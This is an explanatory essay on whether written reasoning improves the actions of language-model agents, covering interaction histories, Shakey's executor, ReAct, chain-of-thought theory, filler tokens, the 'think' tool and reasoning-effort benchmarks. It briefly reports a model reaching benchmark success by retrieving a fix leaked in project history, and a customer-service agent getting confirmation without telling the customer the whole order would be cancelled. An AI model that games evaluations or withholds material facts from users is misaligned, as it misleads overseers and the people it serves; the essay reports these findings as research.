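# Planning and Action in AI Agents: Whether Deliberation Improves Behaviour, and Whether It Counts When Nothing Is Done

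## What planning and acting mean in an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over several steps, using what it has observed so far. The environment may be a folder of program code, a website or a building with a robot in it. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model produces text, and a separate program carries out any commands in that text and returns the results to the model. Before acting, these agents usually write out their reasoning (the *chain of thought*) and often a plan.

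### A small repair

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It reads the code in auth.ts and the file that holds the tests. Then it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a sentence telling the user about the repair, and the loop stops because that message contains no command.

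The example lists commands and results but no reasoning. Suppose that after reading the two files, the model also writes that the code compares a time in seconds with a time in milliseconds, and says it will convert the value and then rerun the tests. All of this is *deliberation*, meaning writing about what to do that doesn't change the environment. The last part is also a *plan*, because it describes several steps before the model takes any of them. The edit is an action, and so are the test runs and file reads if "action" covers every command sent to the environment. The results of these commands (three failures, the text of the files) are *observation*. The closing message to the user is an odd case, because in it the agent says it has reached the goal, which may be false.

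These labels are less distinct in real sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the phases blend together. The second test run in the example verifies the edit, but if a test had failed, the output would have been context for the next attempt.

### What belongs to the history

There is a stricter way to draw these lines, and it is older than language models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, take it over from textbook agent theory. The agent starts with an instruction $o_0$. It makes a call to the environment, $x_1$, and receives an observation, $o_1$; then it makes another call, and so on. After $t$ calls the *interaction history* is

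$$h_t = (o_0, x_1, o_1, x_2, o_2, \ldots, x_t, o_t)$$

and the agent is a function, possibly with some randomness in it, from $h_t$ to the next call $x_{t+1}$. In the repair, $o_0$ is the user's request, $x_1$ the first test run and $o_1$ the report of three failures.

The history $h_t$ has no term for reasoning, so it stays the same length however much the model reasons between $o_1$ and $x_2$. One reason to leave reasoning out is that it works only on what the model already has. It can reveal a consequence that the next command would otherwise have missed, which may be very useful, but it cannot supply a fact about auth.ts that the model lacks. A call can, because its result depends on the file's actual contents. If the model has misdiagnosed the bug, further reasoning may well repeat the mistake, but the tests will keep failing regardless of that reasoning.

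The definition still holds when an agent's earlier reasoning is fed back to the model as input, as happens in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one step can leave separate entries for the reasoning, the command and the command's output, all of which Codex adds to the prompt for the next request to the model. The prompt also holds general instructions and a list of the available tools, whereas the interaction history holds only what has passed between agent and environment. Earlier reasoning is more like notes inside the function, which can change which call comes next without being calls themselves. If the history were defined to include these notes, it would no longer distinguish a system that has checked something from one that has only written about it.

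Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for a system that makes calls to its environment, even if those calls only sense it. By their definition, many systems called "agentic" are not agents, because they reason at length and return an answer without ever extending their history.

### Inspecting the world and changing it

Sensing and changing need separating too. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use the terms *epistemic* for a call that returns an observation and leaves the environment's state alone, and *ontic* for a call that changes the state. Put beside reasoning, the two kinds of call look like this:

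| | Brings in an observation | Changes the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about why a test fails | No | No |
| Reading auth.ts | Yes | No |
| Editing auth.ts | Yes, if only a confirmation | Yes |

A designer can make this division clean in a purpose-built simulator, but it is harder to maintain in ordinary software. Anthropic divides Claude Code's tools in much the same way. Tools that only read or search files can run at the same time, while tools that modify state run one after another to avoid conflicts. The tool that runs shell commands is in the modifying group, although the agent in the example used it to gather information by running the tests. A shell command can print a file or delete it, so the name of the tool does not show which kind of action the agent took.

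An action's *preconditions* are the conditions that must hold before the agent can perform it. In one task built by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, two servers each carry one batch of web traffic, and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on the first server and the second server switched off. A server can be switched off only if it is on and its load is zero. An agent that starts by switching off the second server violates a precondition, because that server still carries a batch, and the simulator ends the episode. They made this rule strict because such an action could be unsafe or physically impossible in a deployed system. If a command names a batch that doesn't exist, the agent only gets an error message and may continue.

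The shortest solution has four steps: release the batch on the second server, assign it to the first, assign the waiting batch to the first, and switch the second server off. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o found this solution in two ways. In one run, the model received a complete written description of the task and returned all four steps at once. This is *offline planning*, which means producing a complete plan from a description before any contact with the environment. In the other run, the model worked in a loop called ReAct, which alternates a written thought, one action and one observation. This is *online planning*, which means choosing actions one after another while observing their results. The model made eight calls in this run, using three to inspect the task, the available actions and the current state, four to carry out the solution, and the last to declare the goal reached.

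Like the offline system, the online agent in the ReAct run had a plan. In the thought before its first change, the model wrote down the whole sequence up to switching off the server. The runs differ in that observations could still have altered the online agent's later steps, whereas the offline answer was final once the model had returned it. The online agent made little use of this opportunity. After its first change, it did not query the state again and relied on the simulator's bare confirmations.

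### Shakey and its executor

An offline plan is only text until an *executor*, the part of the system that turns plans into actions, carries it out. The Stanford Research Institute built an early executor for Shakey, a wheeled robot it worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. It operated in real rooms that had been simplified, with flat floors, even lighting, and boxes and wedges painted so that the camera and range-finder could detect them. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's reports, which describe five levels of control. The lowest was the vehicle itself, followed by simple movements such as rolling forward, then packaged skills such as pushing an object. The fourth level was a planner called STRIPS. The fifth was the executor, a separate program called PLANEX, which carried out the plan and monitored the result.

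STRIPS planned with a model of the world, a list of statements such as "box 1 is in room 1". *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that it had a description of every action, giving the action's preconditions and the statements to add to the model and delete from it. STRIPS searched through sequences of actions until it found one whose predicted outcome satisfied the goal. Fikes acknowledged that this offline planning would not be enough, because an action may not have the effects in its description if a wheel slips or a camera gives wrong information.

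The executor's answer was to work out, for every point in the plan, the smallest set of facts that must hold if the rest of the plan is to succeed. Call this set $K_i$ for the point just before action $i$. It contains the facts that action $i$ needs, $P_i$, plus whatever the later steps need and action $i$ will not itself supply. With $A_i$ for the facts that action $i$ adds,

$$K_i = P_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus A_i)$$

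and for a plan of $n$ steps, $K_{n+1}$ is simply what the goal requires. Before every step the executor compared these sets with the robot's current model, starting from the end of the plan and working backwards. It took the latest set whose facts all held and performed the action that followed. If the goal set held, the task was finished. If no set held, it called STRIPS again, which is *replanning*: discarding or revising a plan after some of it has been carried out.

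Fikes traces an example in which the robot must bring three boxes together. The robot's model misplaces box 1, which is already beside box 2, omits another box that is in the way, and lists a closed door as open. The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into the unlisted box. It photographs the obstacle, adds it to the model and tries the same action again. When it then fails to find box 1 where expected, it takes another picture and corrects the model. The model now shows boxes 1 and 2 side by side, so the executor skips the step of pushing them together. At the closed door, no set of facts in the plan holds any longer, so STRIPS finds a route through two other doors. Once box 3 is in the right room, the executor returns to the original plan for the final push. A single rule leads the executor to repeat a step, skip one and replan. Fikes calls this an anticipated scenario, so it demonstrates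 the design but is not evidence of how often the robot succeeded.

### The case against plans

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought it was a mistake to divide behaviour into planning and execution. In *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next* (1987), he argued that people make this division because their own behaviour seems to them to work that way, and that such intuitions have a poor record. His main argument concerns how detailed a plan should be. If a planner issues the step "move from A to B", a program below it has to find a path round the furniture, and engineers who built such programs for real robots found that they needed another planner. One could go on to plan the accelerations, then the motor currents. Every such system that Brooks knew of stopped planning at some level and passed its commands to a program that turned them directly into motor signals.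 Brooks asked why, if that works at one level, it would not work at the next one up.

Brooks had good examples of movement without planning. A robot arm that presses a tilted peg against a surface with a suitable force will slide the peg into a tight hole, though no program computes where the arm will be. Marc Raibert's running machines regulated hopping height, forward speed and body orientation without planning where each foot would land. For errands like collecting boxes from different rooms, the 1987 paper offers a research programme but no comparable machine. Brooks acknowledged this and proposed that both camps build robots and see which worked better.

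*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments. It pointed out that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and cheaper to experiment in. Today's coding agents work in such environments.

AI agents do not fit fully on either side of the old dispute. An agent in a plain ReAct loop has no separate planner and chooses one action at a time in response to the latest observation. This is somewhat in Brooks's spirit, except that the agent also deliberates in sentences before every step. An agent can also keep a plan without a separate module. Bolin lists, next to the tool that runs shell commands, a tool named update_plan with which the model records and revises its list of steps. A call to this tool takes the form of an action but is in substance deliberation, since it changes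 the list and not the user's code.

The biggest change since Shakey is in how strictly a plan controls behaviour. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, distinguish two arrangements. In the first, the system puts the plan into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop, and the model may or may not follow it. In the second, the plan determines the flow of control, so the program around the model hands out the steps in the order that the plan's structure requires. Shakey's executor was of the second kind. The robot could fail because its model of the rooms was wrong or because a wheel slipped, but it could drift from its plan into another course of action only if the program had a bug. A model that has the plan only in its prompt can drift even when the program works correctly.

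### Two questions about deliberation

The first question about all this writing is whether it improves what the agent does, compared with the same model acting with less of it or none. A success rate alone is a crude measure of this. Oota and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it chose a plan that did not suit the task or because it abandoned one that did, and that it can also succeed by luck while ignoring its plan.

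The other question concerns deliberation that leads to no action. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped the repair of auth.ts just before the edit. By then the agent would have run the tests and read the code, and it might have written a correct diagnosis, but the file would still be broken. The toolkit also has a "plan" mode, where the model explores the code and proposes changes without editing the source files, so an unexecuted plan is sometimes what the user asked for. Does such a plan show that the system can fix the bug?

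*Competence* is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and *performance* is what it actually does on a given occasion. Philosophical accounts of ability define competence more exactly, but this rough definition is enough to tell some cases apart. We could rerun the agent that stopped after two turns, this time without the cap. If it makes the right edit and the tests pass, the capped run was a poor performance by a competent system. If it repeatedly writes the same correct diagnosis and then edits the wrong line, it was competent at finding the bug but not at fixing it.

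## How reasoning in words changes the next action

Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts has read both files and is about to edit one of them. Its language model generates text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by giving a probability to every possible next token, from which the software draws one. The model can write the edit immediately, but if reasoning is switched on, it writes out its reasoning first, and the probabilities for the edit then depend on that text as well as on everything before it. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes the two modes as drawing an action alone and drawing a reasoning trace followed by an action.

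Write $s$ for the situation as the prompt presents it, $z$ for the reasoning text and $a$ for the action. With reasoning on, the chance of a given action is

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, z)$$

The sum runs over every text the model might write, though any one run uses only one of them. Suppose that, in the repair example, the model diagnoses a mix-up of seconds and milliseconds 70% of the time and a time zone problem 30% of the time. If it makes the right edit with probability 0.9 after the first diagnosis and 0.1 after the second, its overall probability of making the right edit is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the same model without reasoning gets the edit right 40% of the time, reasoning has helped. But if the 70% and 30% were swapped, the total would be 0.34, which is worse than not reasoning. If the probability of the right edit is the same after either diagnosis,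 the content of the text has no effect on the action.

Reasoning text can help through its content only if it tends to contain something useful and the next action depends on that content. Most experiments measure these two conditions together.

How long $z$ stays in the prompt also matters. In the thinking mode just described, the software drops each reasoning trace before the next request, whereas Codex keeps it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that when reasoning is kept, an unsupported assumption in one step can be stored and reused, and so affect many later actions.

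### Writing as extra computation

We can expect $z$ to matter even when it adds no information to $s$. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. A longer prompt lets it do more computation in parallel but doesn't add layers. Some problems need many steps in sequence. In a shell game with five cups and fifty swaps, the ball's position after each swap depends on where it was before. A model that has to answer at once must work through all fifty swaps within its fixed layers. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, each line becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass has only one swap to handle.

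Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this precise. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens written before the answer, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve in this way. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

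where $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard model of a step-by-step computer, solves in about $t(n)$ steps, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. On the left, some transformer can match any computation of $t(n)$ steps by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. On the right, no transformer gets much more out of them than roughly the square of that.

Without written tokens, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Theorists widely believe, without proof, that the five-cup game lies outside this class. Letting the number of tokens grow with the logarithm of the input length adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where it would help. Letting it grow in proportion to the input length is enough to solve the five-cup game. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to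 Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that $T$ written steps are enough to compute any function that a circuit of size $T$ computes. A recent survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still reports the same limits.

These are theorems about what some suitably built transformer could do. They don't prove that training will produce such a transformer, or that a given model's reasoning is a computation of this kind.

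A cruder possibility is that extra tokens help regardless of their content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a very small Llama model (34 million parameters) to decide whether any three items in a list of number tuples sum to zero, counting modulo 10. The model failed when it answered immediately, but reached 100% with a row of dots between question and answer. The network computes something at every position, even one that holds only a dot, and here it could use those positions to check pairs of numbers in parallel. Nothing passes from one dot to the next through the text, so dots can't provide the chain of dependent steps that the cup game needs, and a transformer with dots remains inside TC⁰. To learn to use the dots, the model had to train on worked solutions that split the problem into parallel parts, because ordinary step-by-step solutions weren't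 enough. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not improve when given dots.

Some large models can now benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Filler placed before the question had no effect, which makes sense if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

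They also decoded intermediate results from the network's internal activations. With written reasoning, each intermediate value could be decoded just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared in the order of the network's layers, much as in an immediate answer, but spread across the filler positions. Dots and sentences therefore seem to help in different ways. A comparison between reasoning and no reasoning does not separate these effects, so an experimenter who wants to credit the content of the reasoning needs a control with meaningless text of similar length, which few agent studies have.

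### One cycle of ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put reasoning into the agent's loop with a small formal change. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions available in the environment and $\mathcal{L}$ the set of all possible texts, the agent chooses from

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

A choice from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. Like all deliberation, it does not change the environment, but the software adds it to the prompt, so it becomes part of the input for every later choice.

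One of the four test beds was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. In one example, written by a person for the prompt, the task is to put a spray bottle on a toilet. The first thought restates the goal as finding and taking a spray bottle, then placing it. The second lists likely places, including cabinets 1 to 4, the countertop and the sink, and proposes checking them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. The game returns only "OK" after a thought. The next action is going to cabinet 1, and the observation that completes the cycle lists a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. Since the spray bottle isn't there, the list in the earlier thought makes going to cabinet 2 a likely next action. Once the bottle turns up, another thought notes that the next step is to take it, and the remaining actions follow.

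The thought about cabinets brings in general knowledge about where people keep spray bottles and leaves a record of the search order that the model can use several actions later. In another game described by Yao and colleagues, an agent that could only act, without writing such notes, kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. In ALFWorld the model chose when to write a thought, so thoughts and actions didn't strictly alternate, as they did in the question-answering tasks.

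Google's PaLM-540B solved 71% of 134 household games with the best of six ReAct prompts, against 45% with the best prompt that had the thoughts removed. Even the worst ReAct prompt reached 48%. On WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction, adding thoughts raised success from 30.1% to 40.0%. The gains over acting alone were small on two tasks that use Wikipedia lookups. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, acting alone 25.7%, and reasoning with no lookups 29.4%. On the fact-checking task Fever, ReAct scored 60.9%, acting alone 58.9%, and reasoning with no lookups 56.3%.

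In a hand-labelled sample of failures on HotpotQA, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Lookups supplied facts but also made the reasoning more rigid.

### How much of the gain came from the examples

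PaLM-540B had to learn the format from two worked examples in the prompt, both for the same type of task as the one it was given. An agent asked to heat something saw two examples of heating. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed one part of the prompt at a time in the same household game, using four models from 2023 and 2024. These are the models' success rates in percent.

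| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Both examples from a different task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The three GPT models did worse when thoughts were interleaved with actions than when all the guidance came at the start. Replacing the thoughts with an uninformative phrase did little harm or even helped. Every model did very poorly when the examples came from a different type of task. Verma and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how similar the examples are to the task, and that the models were imitating the examples more than reasoning from them.

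I think the first half of this is well supported, but the second half goes beyond what the table shows. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four, lost almost half of its successes when a stock phrase replaced its thoughts, as we would expect if it was using them. The collapse in the last row may also have come from not seeing the right commands. The examples show the model how to use the game's commands, so an agent that must heat a potato but has seen only two examples of putting things away has never been shown a command for heating. Some of the low scores probably reflect trouble with the exact command format. Claude 3 Haiku could not produce a single syntactically correct action, and I can't easily see why else GPT-4 would do so much worse than PaLM-540B had two years earlier.

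Even so, the experiment changes how to interpret the original result. Yao and colleagues compared examples with thoughts against the same examples without them, and the thoughts did help PaLM-540B. But their comparison could not show whether thoughts would still help if the examples matched the task less closely. It also could not show whether the benefit came from the plan the model wrote or from the format it copied.

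### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (ones a program could solve, like finding a shortest path), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. The paper's own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

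This fits the account of writing as extra serial computation. Sprague and colleagues also found that chain of thought helped mainly with working out a problem, not with setting it up. Giving the equations to an external solver worked better still, and an agent can usually do something similar by running a program instead of doing arithmetic in sentences. However, the data are from 2024, before most models had been trained to reason at length, and they concern single answers. Only a small part of the data comes from formal planning tasks.

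In 2025, Anthropic provided a cleaner test for agents by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool called "think". The model calls it like any other tool and passes it a thought. The programmer Willison writes in *The "think" tool* that it "does nothing at all". According to its description, the tool only appends the thought to the log, without obtaining information or changing the database. Calling it is a way to deliberate by taking an action, like calling Codex's update_plan.

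Anthropic tested its "think" tool, which gives an agent a place to reason in words, on τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. With airline customers, the tool raised the success rate from 37.0% to 57.0% when the prompt included examples of how to reason about the airline's rules, and it helped less without them. In the shop setting, which has simpler rules, it raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% without a special prompt. The largest gain therefore combines the effect of the tool with the effect of the examples. Anthropic found no benefit when a task needed only one tool call or had few rules to follow, and it has since recommended the model's built-in reasoning over the tool in most cases.

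Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, required five models to use the tool before every step. Success fell in 10 of 15 combinations of model and setting. GPT-5 dropped from 74.8% to 69.6% in the shop and from 50.7% to 42.0% at the airline, while GPT-4.1 fell in the shop but gained eight points at the airline. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because forcing a model to think at every step is a different treatment from giving it the option.

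One of their cases shows how a reasonable thought can make the next action worse. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose in a larger order, but the system could only cancel whole orders. Without the tool, GPT-4o told the customer this, and the customer decided to keep the order. With the tool, the model reviewed the request in a private thought, then asked the customer only for the reason for cancelling. The customer confirmed without being told that the rest of the order would be cancelled too. When Li and colleagues inserted the missing information into failed conversations, the agent's next change to the database was more often correct. When a task depends on another person's decision, the next action is often a message, and reasoning helps only if the message includes the relevant part of it.

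### Reasoning effort in the agents of 2026

Current models let the user set a level of reasoning effort, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on $z$ with the rest of the system held fixed. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort levels for eight models. More effort often solved more tasks overall, but some tasks solved at a lower level failed at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at the "extra high" setting that it had failed at "high", and failed eight that it had solved. However, each task ran only once per level, and a check with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The losses therefore don't prove that the extra reasoning caused those failures, but they do show that a small change in the total is weak evidence about any one task.

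Reasoning effort also changed what the agents did. The original version of one set of software repair tasks accidentally left the correct fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at the top effort level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of its apparent problem-solving ability came from finding the existing fix. Reasoning can also replace actions. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

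Other tests from this year disagree about the sign of the effect:

- On computer-use tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), going from low to high effort helped five of ten models, left four unchanged and hurt one. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, because it used up its 20 permitted steps in repetitive reasoning loops.
- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised task completion for both models tested at several levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, by reducing failed searches.
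- In *LOLPlay* (2026), where agents play League of Legends in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed 9, 9 and 6 of 36 tasks at low, medium and high effort. The game doesn't wait, and Astra's response time more than doubled between the lowest and the highest setting.
- *ToolSearcher* (2026) found no overall gain from built-in thinking when three general-purpose models had to pick the right tools from a large collection.

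Three tasks out of 36 is a small difference, and *LOLPlay* does not isolate delay as the cause. A result of "no change" may also mean very little when scores are already at the maximum. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two programming tasks, and the model got full marks every time.

In *CLASHarness*, raising a given model's reasoning effort usually helped or made no difference. Across the ten models tested, however, those that wrote more reasoning tokens succeeded less often (a correlation of −0.70). Weaker models may write more because they are stuck, so comparing models with each other can make reasoning look harmful when it isn't.

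Reasoning sometimes does harm by taking the place of an observation that would have settled the matter. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned about whether an online document was reachable, wrongly concluded that it was not, and never ran the search. Another agent got a calculation wrong by working through it in its reasoning, whereas the same agent without reasoning used the code tool and got it right. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that, in simulated physical environments, thinking first improved perception and planning for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 but lowered their success on tasks that required precise movement, such as alignment.

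By contrast, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that trained agents that wrote more before each tool call made fewer calls, and that over 70% of these succeeded, a clearly higher rate than for agents that called tools quickly and often. I think reasoning helps more when the agent can work out what to do from facts already in the prompt than when it lacks a fact or has little time. How much reasoning is too much depends on the resources it uses.

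### A key, a door and two kinds of regret

A change in success after reasoning doesn't show whether the reasoning improved the model's picture of the situation or its use of that picture. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate the two. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The agent has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. At every step the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, but nothing about earlier moves. For each of 3,194 decisions, across 200 attempts, the data include the action the model was forced to give before writing any reasoning and the one it gave afterwards.

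The method needs estimates of what the model represents and what it prefers. To estimate what the model represents, Okcu and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that use the network's activations to predict the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. They call the probes' output, a probability distribution $q$ over possible states, the model's belief. To estimate what the model prefers, they used inverse reinforcement learning, fitting a value $g$ to each state so that the model's actual choices would look as sensible as possible. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that results from action $a$ in state $s$, then $g(T(s,a))$ is the value of taking that action there.

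The *belief-action gap* is what the chosen action $a$ loses compared with the best single action under the belief:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

The *value of perfect information* is what an agent would gain on average if it learned the true state before choosing:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\Big[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))\Big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]$$

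Added together, they give the expected regret, the average shortfall against an agent that always knows where it is.

To illustrate the split, suppose the agent is in one of two neighbouring cells. Cell A has the key directly above it and walls to the left and below. Cell B is to the right of A and has walls on its other three sides. Reaching the key is worth 10, being in A is worth 4 and being in B is worth 2. Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The first two columns below give the value of each move when the agent knows which cell it is in, and the last two give the average values under two beliefs about which cell that is.

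| Move | In A | In B | A 80%, B 20% | A 50%, B 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Left | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Down | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best move once the cell is known | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 7 |

Suppose that before reasoning the probe gives A a probability of 80%, and the model moves left. The best single move is up, so $R$ = 8.4 − 4 = 4.4. Knowing the cell would add $I$ = 8.8 − 8.4 = 0.4, so the regret is 4.8. After reasoning the probe is evenly split, and the model moves up. Now $R$ = 6 − 6 = 0 and $I$ = 7 − 6 = 1, so the regret is 1. The action has improved relative to the belief, even though the belief has become less certain. $R$ can be zero even when the move is wrong, because moving up takes the agent into a wall if it is really in B.

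The measured averages moved in the same directions:

| | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. In states the probes had not been trained on, their best guess was within one cell of the agent's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Accuracy on whether the agent had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with the available information without making the estimate of the state more precise.

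The fall in $R$ is weaker evidence than it looks. The values were fitted separately before and after reasoning, each time to the model's own actions at that stage. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% after. A better fit tends to lower $R$ by itself, because the chosen action then more often has the highest fitted value. The model's choices may simply have become more regular. The vaguer beliefs should also be interpreted carefully, because the probes read only the last three tokens before the action. At the end of a reasoning trace, these tokens may have more to do with the answer than with the agent's position. The network can still attend to the grid in the prompt.

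Three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall provide more direct evidence, though very little of it. When asked separately, the model correctly reported in all three cases that the way was blocked. The separate question may have brought out information that played no part in the decision, so these cases show only that the agent's actions can conflict with the model's answers. Experiments with betting machines and poker have looked for this mismatch on a larger scale.

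### When the action settles

Okcu and colleagues then tracked how the model's choice changed during its reasoning in 1,276 decisions. They stopped each trace at up to 80 points, forced the model to answer and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. The move the model finally made had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 during the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they counted only the text before the first mention of a candidate move, so the model was not just repeating a move it had already named.

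The *commitment point* is the earliest place in the trace after which the preferred move never changes again. Its median position was 49% of the way through the trace. In the 753 decisions where the text also contained an identifiable conclusion, the preference nearly always settled before that conclusion, by a median of 523 tokens.

The commitment point is the last change in the preferred move, which can be identified only in hindsight. Any sequence of changes has a last one, so this point need not be a moment of decision. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and even when one move had a probability above 0.9, there was still a 9% chance of a later change. Stopping at the commitment point would by definition have produced the same action with half the text, but an agent in the middle of its reasoning can't tell that it has passed that point. The second half may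 have been a check that happened to change nothing, rather than pretence.

The model seldom corrected its view of the grid when it changed its preferred move. At regular points in 46 decisions, it also answered questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move coincided with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all the answers stayed correct. The questions covered only the immediate surroundings, so they would not have revealed an error about the route further ahead.

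### Changing the text and changing the activations

None of this shows that the text *causes* the action. A hidden computation could produce both the sentences and the preference, and would have led to the same action even if the words had been different. Testing this requires changing the text and checking whether the action changes.

Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and the opening part of the reasoning from another, where the agent had made a different move. They tested 396 such pairs, cutting the borrowed reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. The borrowed reasoning outweighed the grid at every cut, with its move receiving an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the actual grid. The size of the effect at the 10% cut is surprising, since the eventual move in ordinary traces had an average probability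 of only 0.35 that early, so the chosen pairs may not be typical. One plausible explanation is that reasoning traces begin largely by describing the grid, and a borrowed description puts the agent in the wrong cell.

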